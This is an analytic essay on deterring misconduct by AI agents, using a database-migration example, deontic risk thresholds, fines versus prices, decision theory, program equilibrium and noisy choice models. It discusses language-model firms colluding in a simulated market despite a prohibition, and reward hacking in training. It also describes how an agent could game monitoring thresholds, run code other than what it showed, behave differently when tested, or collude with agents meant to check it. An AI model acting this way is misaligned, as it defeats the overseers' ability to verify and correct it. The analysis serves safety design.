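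Some defenders of thresholds reply that a rule against killing the innocent protects each person separately. Each skier can object only to the risk that he is innocent, and nobody faces the combined risk, so we may shoot both. This avoids the paradox, but it allows many small risks. If an agent exposes each of 1,000 customers to an independent 4% risk of losing their record, it will destroy 40 records on average, although no customer's risk exceeds the threshold. Huemer finds a similar problem in criminal justice, where any system that convicts on less than certain evidence will almost certainly punish someone innocent. The reply also doesn't help with rules that don't protect individuals, such as a rule against using a password.

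Another reply uses an absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentional harm to the innocent but can allow harm that an agent foresees and doesn't intend. An agent may be certain what it intends even when it can't be certain what will happen. Huemer objects that people can't be completely certain of their intentions either. He then considers the harder case of someone who intends to harm a particular person but isn't sure whether that person is innocent. Defenders of the doctrine have to specify how likely innocence must be before the rule applies, so they face the threshold problem again.

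The company could instead apply the threshold to the agent's whole policy. After moving the first database, the agent could take a further risk of only about 1%, so it couldn't move the second. This drops the assumption that each move is permissible whatever else the agent does. But it can also forbid long tasks whose individual steps carry little risk. A task of 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.01% risk, has a total risk of about 9.5% and would be forbidden, while an agent that treated each step as a separate decision could do all of them.

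Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, criticises the related idea of ignoring possibilities whose probability is below a threshold. Which possibilities an agent ignores then depends on how it divides them up. It might take an 8% risk of destroying a record seriously, but ignore the same risk when it is split into a 4% risk from a software bug and a 4% risk from a disk failure. The agent also becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both are below the threshold.

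*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes rounding risks when every option is above the threshold, and rejects the view that the agent should then take the smaller risk whatever the sacrifice. Under rounding, a difference in risk has overriding importance only when the threshold lies between the two options' risks. An agent with a 5% threshold would make any sacrifice to reduce a risk from 6% to 4%, but could consider whether reducing it from 7% to 6% was worth the sacrifice.

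### Where the threshold could come from

Thresholds can also look arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 27% risk should be fine and a 28% risk absolutely forbidden. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational whatever your attitude to risk.

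In Tarsney's example, you have a ticket to a game but may, with probability $p$, have promised to help a friend paint her house. Apart from the promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Tarsney represents the value of keeping a promise as $+\infty$ and of breaking one as $-\infty$, though he doesn't take the infinities literally.

| | You promised (probability $p$) | You didn't (probability $1-p$) |
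|---|---|---|
| Paint | $+\infty$ | 5 |
| Go to the game | $-\infty$ | 20 |

Painting is always worth at least 5, and only painting can reach $+\infty$. Painting reaches the crucial level of 20 with probability $p$, and the game reaches it with probability $1-p$, so painting dominates if $p$ is at least 50%.

This gives a threshold that no one has to choose by hand, but only if obedience counts as the best possible outcome. If obeying a prohibition merely avoids the worst outcome, the careful migration is worth 7 whether or not the rule forbids the shortcut. The shortcut still has a chance of being worth 10, so the careful migration doesn't dominate it unless the shortcut is certain to break the rule. A threshold of 50% also seems too high for a rule that is supposed to be absolute, since it would allow a 40% risk of killing someone. Tarsney calls his answer to the problem of combined risks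 intuitively imperfect.

A large finite penalty avoids the paradox. If the penalty for destroying a record is 1,000, each 4% risk carries an expected penalty of 40, so two acts that are each worth more than 40 are together worth more than their combined expected penalty of 80. But a large enough gain can justify even a certain violation. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what was distinctive about following rules. For an engineer, it may still be the best choice, because the agent can use it to judge which of two risks is worse.

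### When a fine becomes a price

Another problem with a finite penalty is that the agent may treat it as the price of permission. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as a payment for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a detriment for doing what is forbidden.

Prices and sanctions require different information. Suppose the migration agent gains 3 from each shortcut. If a shortcut does 2 of damage to the company, a price of 2 leads the agent to take it, for a combined gain of 1. If the damage is 4, the same price leads to a combined loss of 1. Errors in setting the size of a sanction matter less, because any amount above 3 deters the agent if detection is certain. But the company has to know whether the shortcut should be forbidden. Cooter therefore recommends prices when officials can measure the harm, and sanctions when they know what people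 should do.

The best-known evidence that a fine can weaken a rule comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. For 20 weeks, they recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. No centre charged for lateness during the first four weeks. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres served as controls.

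Lateness at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high. The control centres showed no similar change.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine made the extra time look like something they could buy. Or they may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation works even if the parents never accepted the rule. Suppose the migration agent fears a 25% chance of a shutdown, which would lower its payoff by 20. The shortcut is then worth 5, so the agent migrates carefully. If the company announces that the penalty is only a fine of 4, the shortcut is worth 9 and the agent takes it. Removing the fine would not bring back the fear of a shutdown.

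With only six treated centres in one city, the study can't show how common the effect is. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives can weaken or strengthen people's social motives. A small charge can also work well. When Ireland introduced a 15-cent levy on plastic bags in 2002, their use fell by about 90%. However, shops had previously given the bags away, so shoppers may have felt little obligation for the levy to displace. Penalties also reduced violations in the laboratory inspection experiments discussed earlier. It seems safest to conclude that a small fine can backfire when people previously felt obliged to comply or feared something worse.

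### A prohibition against an enforced rule

AI agents might respond differently from parents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with enforced rules in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose. Each model saw the recent history of the market and kept notes between rounds, but the firms couldn't talk to each other. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market, each specialising in one product.

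The experiment had three conditions:

- **No rules:** the prompt told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- **Prohibition:** the prompt also forbade collusion, dividing the market and restricting output.
- **Enforced rules:** a program looked for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Every round, each firm received a notice of both firms' status and advice on how to recover its good standing.

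The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gave six pairings and 90 runs per condition.

The researchers measured collusion by market concentration and specialisation. The concentration of a product's market is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. A firm's specialisation is the standard deviation of its output across the products divided by its mean output. A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other scores 0.88.

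They compared both measures with their equilibrium values for a single round and combined them into a scale from 0 to 4. A run scored 4 (severe) if specialisation was more than 150% above its equilibrium value, if concentration was more than 80% above its own, or if specialisation was more than 100% above and concentration more than 50% above.

| | No rules | Prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
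| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the mean score in all six pairings. The prohibition lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 2.93 to 3.60.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind models under pressure to optimise. The result supports this for these models and this prompt, which made profit their objective. But the prohibition also warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, so it wasn't purely an appeal to a rule. It also told each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit, which a model could read as permission to specialise.

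Enforcement's success is also hard to attribute to the fines alone. The notices included advice to diversify across products and an update on each firm's progress every round, while the prohibition stayed the same. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

The outcome measures also overlap with the signals that triggered enforcement. The program monitored concentration and specialisation, so a firm could avoid fines by making more of its second product, which would automatically lower its collusion score even if the firm wasn't necessarily competing. Lower profits aren't clear evidence of competition either, because they partly reflect the fines. Prices and the benefit to consumers would be a better test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm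 market leaves out much of what happens in real markets.

Enforcement did not deter every violation either. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers use the same condition for deterrence that we applied to the shortcut. If dividing the market raised a firm's profit by 20%, a fine of 35% of profit would deter it only if it followed at least 48% of the rounds in which the firm colluded. Some firms may have judged the fines worth paying, or they may have needed several fines to learn what the program would punish.

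The experiment didn't turn enforcement off partway through a run, as the day-care centres did with their fine. If it had, an agent that accepted the rule should have kept diversifying, while one that cared only about the fines should have gone back to dividing the market once it learned they had stopped. The researchers would also have to clear the agents' notes, because a model might otherwise keep following a strategy it wrote down while the fines were in force.

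## Checks that predict the agent's policy

Audits and fines respond to what the agent has already done. A company can also try to predict what an agent would do with a job, and give the job only to agents that it expects to migrate carefully. The supervisor that simulated the agent's policy in Langlois and Everitt's gridworld worked similarly. Such a check can change which policy is best for the agent without changing the payoff of anything the agent can do once it has the job. Its effect therefore depends on whether the agent chooses one act at a time or a whole policy.

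### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to pay him when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he is good at detecting lies and takes only people he expects to pay.

Suppose that rescue is worth 100 to the traveller, that paying costs her 10, and that the driver predicts correctly with probability $r$ whether she would pay. If her policy is to pay, she gets the lift with probability $r$ and ends up with 90. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the lift only if the driver makes a mistake, and then keeps the full 100. Paying is the better policy if

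$$90r > 100(1-r), \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{10}{19} \approx 0.53$$

so the driver has to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert, $r$ = 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| In the desert, $r$ = 0.6 | 54 | 40 |
| In the desert, $r$ = 0.99 | 89.1 | 1 |
| In the city, any $r$ | 90 | 100 |

Once she is in the city, refusing is better by 10, however accurate the driver is. But suppose 1,000 travellers who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse all met a driver with 99% accuracy. About 990 payers would reach the city and end up with 90 each. About 10 refusers would also get there and have 100 each, but the other 990 would die in the desert. Anyone who met only the rescued travellers would see that the refusers had more money and think that refusing was the better policy.

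The same calculation works for the migration agent. Suppose the company gives it the job only if it predicts the agent will work carefully, and that an agent without the job gets 0. The careful policy is worth $7r$ and the shortcut policy $10(1-r)$, so the careful policy is better if $r$ is above 10/17, or about 0.59. If a rejected agent can still ask a human, which is worth 6, the careful policy is worth $6 + r$ and the shortcut policy $10 - 4r$. The careful policy is now better only if the company's predictions are right more than 80% of the time, because the agent loses less by being turned down.

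If we treat policies as the options, this check changes the agent's incentives. But once the agent has the job, the payoffs are still 10 and 7, so the check gives it no new reason to migrate carefully. If the agent will take the shortcut whenever it can, an accurate check just keeps it from getting the job.

### Choosing by act

According to causal decision theory, the traveller should refuse to pay once she is in the city. Nothing she does there can send her back to the desert, and refusing saves her 10. If she foresees this while still in the desert, she can't honestly tell the driver that she will pay, and he will probably leave her behind. She is much like Hedden's professor, who could not make himself write the article by deciding to.

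Awkwardly, the theory recommends giving up its own way of choosing. With a driver who is 99% accurate, the traveller in the desert should be willing to give up to 88.1 for a device that would force her to pay in the city, as long as the driver took it into account. Like the general who burned his bridge, she would gain by losing an option. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had, which saves the cost of the device. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

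Causal decision theorists also reply that some situations reward irrational people. A predictor could reward only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but this wouldn't show that we should choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a particular way of deciding, whereas the driver cares only about what the traveller would do. Anyone who would predictably pay can get the lift, however they reach that decision. This seems to answer the charge that the case is unfair, but it doesn't answer the causal decision theorist's other point, that the traveller already has her lift by the time she decides whether to pay.

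### Evidence that comes too late

Evidential decision theory, which uses the probability of each outcome given the act, can favour paying only while the traveller doesn't know whether she will be rescued. Being someone who pays is good evidence of being rescued, so if she had to authorise the payment before finding out whether the driver would take her, she would do so whenever $r$ was above 10/19. Once she knows she is in the city, the probability that she has been rescued is 1 whether or not she pays. Paying tells her nothing new and costs 10, so she refuses. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, concludes that she dies in the desert because she can foresee this reasoning.

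So the theory's recommendation depends on what the traveller knows, and knowing more makes her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent to leave a second box, which contains $1,000. In the original problem the agent can't see whether the $1,000,000 is there, and evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000. In the variant both boxes are transparent, and the theory recommends taking both if both are full. An agent who followed the theory would therefore pay to avoid seeing what is in the boxes.

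The variant has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, but many people who think the traveller should pay also think the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If so, the intuition that the traveller should pay is weak evidence about what is rational for an agent that cares only about its payoff.

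A better-known complaint is that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, which means doing things because they would be good signs rather than because they would help. The philosopher David Lewis based this charge on Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Lewis chose the wrong case, because other theories give the same answer there for different reasons.

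### Choosing by policy

Functional decision theory is one of those other theories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer. Similarly, the driver works out what the traveller's decision procedure would produce, and she later runs that procedure herself. She should therefore choose the output that would have the best results, counting its effect on the driver's prediction. If the procedure's output were a refusal, he would probably have left her in the desert, so she pays.

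Updateless decision theory reaches the same conclusion by comparing policies directly. The agent works out which policy would have been best before it learned anything, then follows it. The best policy here includes paying on arrival in the city, and reaching the city doesn't change that calculation, so the threshold of 10/19 still applies after the rescue. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of functional decision theory also compares policies, although the difference doesn't matter in this case.

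Many people find it strange that the traveller should give up 10 to avoid a death that she knows has not happened. Defenders can reply that people who reason this way are much more likely to reach the city. It is harder to say what would have been different if a fixed procedure had given another output. The procedure logically could not give another output for the same input, just as 6288 and 1048 could not add up to anything but 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

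The gap matters in practice because the agent has to know which predictions depend on its reasoning. Suppose another driver predicts just as accurately, but from a club badge that most payers happen to wear. Changing what the traveller's procedure recommends wouldn't change her badge, so she should refuse to pay this driver. It is harder to say what an AI agent should do about a classifier trained on the records of similar agents. The classifier may depend on features that this agent's reasoning produced, even though it doesn't simulate that reasoning.

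Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defends, avoids these questions. A resolute agent chooses the best plan she can and carries it out because she has adopted it, even if another act would look better when the time comes. A resolute traveller who decides in the desert to pay will pay in the city. Unlike an updateless agent, she may have no reason to pay if she never made the plan. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* discusses resolute choice alongside David Gauthier's work, described below.

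It is hard to explain why a plan should still bind her once it has got her to the city. If breaking the plan would bother her by more than 10, paying has the higher utility, and a causal decision theorist would agree that she should pay. If it would bother her less than that, she is acting against her own preferences for the sake of an earlier decision. A defender can say that resolute people do better over the whole episode, but that is again an argument for having the policy, and the dispute is about whether such arguments still count once she is in the city.

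### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies similar reasoning to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate, for example by sharing disk space. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A straightforward maximiser always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and defects against everyone else. She therefore differs from an agent that would follow a rule it accepts whether or not anyone could predict its behaviour.

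If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would get 2 from each other and straightforward maximisers would get 0. If dispositions were invisible, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier thinks people are translucent, meaning that others can often tell what they are like, but not always. His condition uses three numbers:

- $s$ is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
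- $p$ is the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate.
- $q$ is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who exploits her.

All other meetings end in mutual defection, which is worth 0. With the payoffs above, a constrained maximiser expects $2ps - q(1-s)$ and a straightforward maximiser expects $3qs$. Constrained maximisation is therefore the better disposition if

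$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{2s}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.3. The ratio $p/q$ is 3, so constrained maximisation is better if more than a quarter of the population practises it. If half the population does, constrained maximisation is worth 0.75 and straightforward maximisation is worth 0.45. If only a tenth does, the values are −0.09 and 0.09.

The condition assumes that the rest of the population is fixed. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines the model to include accidental exploitation but objects that the argument works only for a single chooser who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition, the share $s$ depends on those choices. In the example, if few people start as constrained maximisers, the others have no reason to become constrained maximisers, so the argument can't show that all rational people would do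 so.

Gauthier also needs to show that acting on the disposition is rational. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, he argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of the cooperation it makes possible, and then rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) accepts that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that acting on it must then be rational too. He points out that it could also be in our interests to be disposed to carry out our threats, if others could see that we were.

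Suppose you threaten to ruin a harvest you share with a neighbour unless he gives you 10, and that you would lose 50 by ruining it. If he can see that you would do it, he will probably give you the 10, so it is worth being disposed to carry out the threat. If he refuses anyway, you would lose 50 for nothing by ruining the harvest, but on Gauthier's early view it would still be rational to do so.

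The example also challenges the defence of paying the driver, though the cases differ in one way. The traveller who pays is carrying out the policy that got her rescued, whereas the threat has already failed by the time you carry it out. A defender of choice by policy can still say that you should carry out the threat if such failures are rare enough, and many people will take that as a reason to reject the view. A company that only wants to know which agent to trust with a job can predict what each agent would do without judging whether doing it would be rational.

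### Programs that read each other

Software agents might be able to read each other's dispositions directly. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player in a one-shot game submits a computer program. Each program can read the text of the others, and running the programs determines what the players do. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different one.

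For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate and each get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 0. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), this result goes back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

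Unlike defecting in the original game, submitting a different program here changes what the other player's program does, so cooperation can be a best response even for a causal decision theorist. Neither player needs to be resolute, because neither has anything left to decide after submitting a program.

Tennenholtz also proves a general version. Players can sustain any payoffs that some choice of strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could force on that player, which is 0 in this game. The payoffs can be unequal. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. If either player deviates, the other's program defects. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which payoffs the players get, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

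Comparing the programs' source code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs.

Alternatively, each program can simulate the other and copy what it does. But two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this by making the program cooperate outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and simulate the other program the rest of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, two of these programs run an average of 99 nested simulations before one cooperates outright, and every level above then copies it. A player who always defects against this program gets $3\varepsilon = 0.03$ on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. The method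 needs changing for three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if each simulation has to simulate both other players, it starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Programs can also look for proofs about each other, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). One such program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof. Löb's theorem removes this circularity. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A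 proof that DupocBot cooperates would make it cooperate, so the theorem applies, and the two programs find a proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough.

Programs that cooperate with their own copies don't always cooperate with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot cooperates in this match, so DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. The two programs must choose opposite actions because swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and DupocBot can't be the one that gets exploited. The paper also reports that CupodBot doesn't cooperate with itself, although it cooperates by default.

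### When the reading is imperfect

Suppose each player's program is written to cooperate with conditional cooperators and defect against defectors, but classifies the other program correctly only with probability $a$, independently of whether the other program makes a mistake. Two conditional cooperators then get $2a$ each on average. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets $3(1-a)$ on average. Switching lowers the player's average payoff if $a$ is above 0.6, so, as with the driver, the classification can be far from perfect and still remove the incentive to defect.

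Errors in predicting an agent's policy matter when they let the agent change that policy without the other side noticing. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about the other program instead of its full code. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing the beliefs that the other side receives, then the equilibria in which players don't randomise have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. An agent that can tell tests apart from real work can similarly change how it behaves in real work without changing its test results.

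Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight simple programs in which the more successful ones spread. They varied how cautious the programs were and how much a signal reduced their uncertainty about the other program's identity. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% confident that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the signals reflected how the programs behaved, every equilibrium at this caution level led to defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% at a caution level of 0.5, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

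These thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The general pattern may be more reliable than the numbers. Cooperation isn't always desirable, because Duclaux and colleagues use it to represent collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. A company that relies on one agent to report another may want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

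### When the code shown is not the code run

Tennenholtz's computer compares the programs and then runs those same files. If the players instead run their own programs and only show each other a file, a player can show the cooperative program and run one that defects. The other player's program then cooperates, and the cheater gets 3 instead of 2. Both players have this reason to cheat, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium, no matter how carefully they read the files.

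The players need some way to check that the program that runs is the one in the file. Suppose a check discovers a substitution with probability $v$ before the other side acts, and the other side then defects. Cheating has an expected value of $3(1-v)$, so it is no longer worthwhile once $v$ exceeds one third. The players are then relying on an ordinary probability of detection, and the cheat must not be able to foresee or tamper with the check.

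A company that reads an agent's code before giving it the migration job has the same problem. For an agent built on a language model, the relevant code includes the model's weights, instructions, stored notes and the tools it can call, since changing any of these could change what the agent does. If the agent can edit its notes after the company has read them, the policy it follows during the migration may differ from the one the company checked.

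## Noisy agents and agents that learn

So far, we have assumed that agents always take the option with the highest expected utility. Under that assumption, if the shortcut gains 3, an expected penalty of 2.9 deters nobody and one of 3.1 deters everybody. Real agents make mistakes, learn from limited experience and misjudge how closely anyone is watching them. These faults weaken constraints that change an option's value, but not constraints that remove the option.

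### Logit choice

Logit choice is a standard model of an agent that picks better options more often, but not always. The agent takes option $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{EU(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{EU(b)/T}}$$

where $T$ is the noise and the sum runs over all the options. With noise near 0, the agent almost always takes its best option. With very high noise, it picks at random. Many papers use the rationality parameter $\lambda = 1/T$ instead, including *EvoQRE* (2026), which applies the formula to simulated traffic.

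Suppose a check catches the shortcut half the time and reduces the agent's payoff by 12 when it does. The shortcut is then worth 4 on average, and the careful route is worth 7. An agent choosing between these two takes the shortcut with probability $1/(1 + e^{3/T})$, where $T$ is the noise level. This probability is 4.7% at $T = 1$ and 27% at $T = 3$.

The next table compares this penalty with two other constraints. It gives the share of tasks in which the agent completes the shortcut, assuming one attempt per task. The block stops 60% of attempts, and a failed attempt is worth 0, so an attempt is again worth 4.

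| Constraint | No noise | Noise 1 | Noise 3 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| Penalty of 12, detection 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 27% | 50% |
| Block that holds in 60% of attempts | 0% | 1.9% | 11% | 20% |
| Enforced removal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty and the block discourage attempts equally, but the block also stops most of the attempts that the agent still makes. Whatever the agent wants or believes, the block lets only 40% of single attempts succeed, and removing the shortcut lets none succeed. The penalty sets no such limit, so an agent that doesn't know about it, or that values the shortcut at 1,000, takes the shortcut almost every time.

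A company can compensate for noise with a larger penalty. Reducing shortcuts to 1% takes a penalty of about 15 at noise 1 and about 34 at noise 3, but no finite penalty reduces them to 0.

Noise makes the earlier restriction test easier to run, because a noisy agent sometimes migrates carefully and sometimes asks a human even when the shortcut is available. Under logit choice, the ratio of careful migrations to requests for help depends only on the values of those two options. At noise 3, the agent migrates carefully 1.4 times as often as it asks, with or without the shortcut. If deleting the shortcut changes that ratio, the deletion did more than remove an option.

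This assumes the logit formula is right. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) lists two robust patterns in human choice that no model in this family can produce. One is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior version of an option makes the original more popular. The other is choice overload, in which having many options changes how people choose. An agent with either tendency could fail the ratio test after a deletion that changed no payoffs.

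Habits can also affect an agent's choices. In *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Hyland (2026) models agents that weigh utility against the cognitive effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits. A simple version multiplies each option's exponential term in the logit formula by the agent's old probability of choosing that option. If the agent used to take the shortcut in 90% of tasks, then under the penalty of 12 at noise 1 it still takes it in 31% of tasks, rather than 4.7%. The same formula gives the best policy for a language model whose training penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour, where $T$ is the size of that training penalty.

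### When the auditor is noisy too

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended noisy choice to games in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) explains that each player also correctly takes the others' mistakes into account. Each player's choice probabilities depend on the others', so the equilibrium is a set of probabilities that are all noisy responses to one another.

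In the inspection game from earlier, a violation was worth $3 - 12p$ to the agent at audit rate $p$. If the agent violates with probability $v$, an audit is worth $8v - 4$ to the auditor. The logit equilibrium solves

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3 - 12p)/T}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8v - 4)/T}}$$

Doubling the reward gap, the difference between getting away with a violation and being caught, replaces the 12 with 24. The solutions are approximately:

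| Noise | Violations, gap 12 | Violations, gap 24 | Audits, gap 12 | Audits, gap 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 29% | 29% | 16% |
| 3 | 35% | 19% | 40% | 31% |

Without noise, the violation rate depended only on the auditor's payoffs. A noisy agent doesn't need to be indifferent between its options, so its own penalty affects how often it commits violations. At noise 1, the tougher penalty reduces undetected violations from about 28% of tasks to 25%, whereas it increased them in the model without noise.

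This matches the laboratory experiments better than Tsebelis's equilibrium, since tougher punishment reduced both offending and inspection in those experiments. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) points to a general reason why noisy models do better. A small change in payoffs can reverse an exact best response, while a logit response changes gradually.

The model's free parameter, though, makes a good fit easier to achieve. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* reports that $\lambda = 1.05$ fitted one set of two-by-two games best, which is a noise level of about 0.95 in the units of those games' payoffs. That figure can't be carried over to games with other payoffs, let alone to language models.

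### Accidental violations

A logit agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lower its payoff more. Accidental violations don't become rarer in this way, because the agent never chose them. Suppose the careful migration breaks the rule by accident 10% of the time, for example because a script copies a restricted table. If the probability of detection is 0.5 and the penalty is $L$, the careful route is worth $7 - 0.05L$.

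| Penalty | Shortcut | Careful route | Ask a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | −5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The careful route is still the best option with a penalty of 12, but asking is better with a penalty of 30. The higher penalty therefore leads a well-meaning but fallible agent to avoid the work the company wanted done.

False alarms produced a similar squeeze earlier, but there a more accurate check could relieve it. Accidents are real violations, so a check that catches more shortcuts catches more accidents in the same proportion. If accidents happen at rate $e$ and the expected penalty for a violation is $dL$, the careful route is best when

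$$\frac{3}{1-e} \leq dL \leq \frac{1}{e}$$

At an accident rate of 10%, the expected penalty has to be between 3.3 and 10. Above 25%, no penalty works, however the company divides it between detection and severity.

One argument for still penalising accidents is that it gives the agent a reason to take care. Suppose the agent can double-check its scripts, which lowers its payoff by 0.3 but cuts accidents from 10% to 2%. Double-checked migration is then worth 6.4 at a penalty of 30, so the agent double-checks instead of asking. The harsh penalty causes harm only when extra care is unavailable or lowers the payoff too much.

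Another solution is to penalize violations less when the agent reports them. If the penalty is 30 for detected violations and 5 for reported ones, the careful route is worth 6.5 to an agent that reports its accidents, while taking the shortcut and reporting it is worth 5. The company also learns about the accidents, but only those the agent notices.

Many agents are both noisy and accident-prone. At noise 3, with these three options, raising the penalty from 12 to 30 reduces shortcuts from 19% of tasks to 1%. Careful migration stays at about 45%, and asking rises from 38% to 53%. Removing the shortcut would eliminate shortcut violations without raising the penalty for accidents.

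### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

In Becker's model, an agent that cares only about its average payoff responds to the expected fine, so a 2% chance of losing 50 deters it as much as a 20% chance of losing 5. An agent that learns from experience has to discover that average by being fined.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction on models in training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. The score can rise without the answers getting better. Wang and colleagues call the unearned part of the score "rent" and measure it as the gap between the training score and a "gold" score from two larger reward models.

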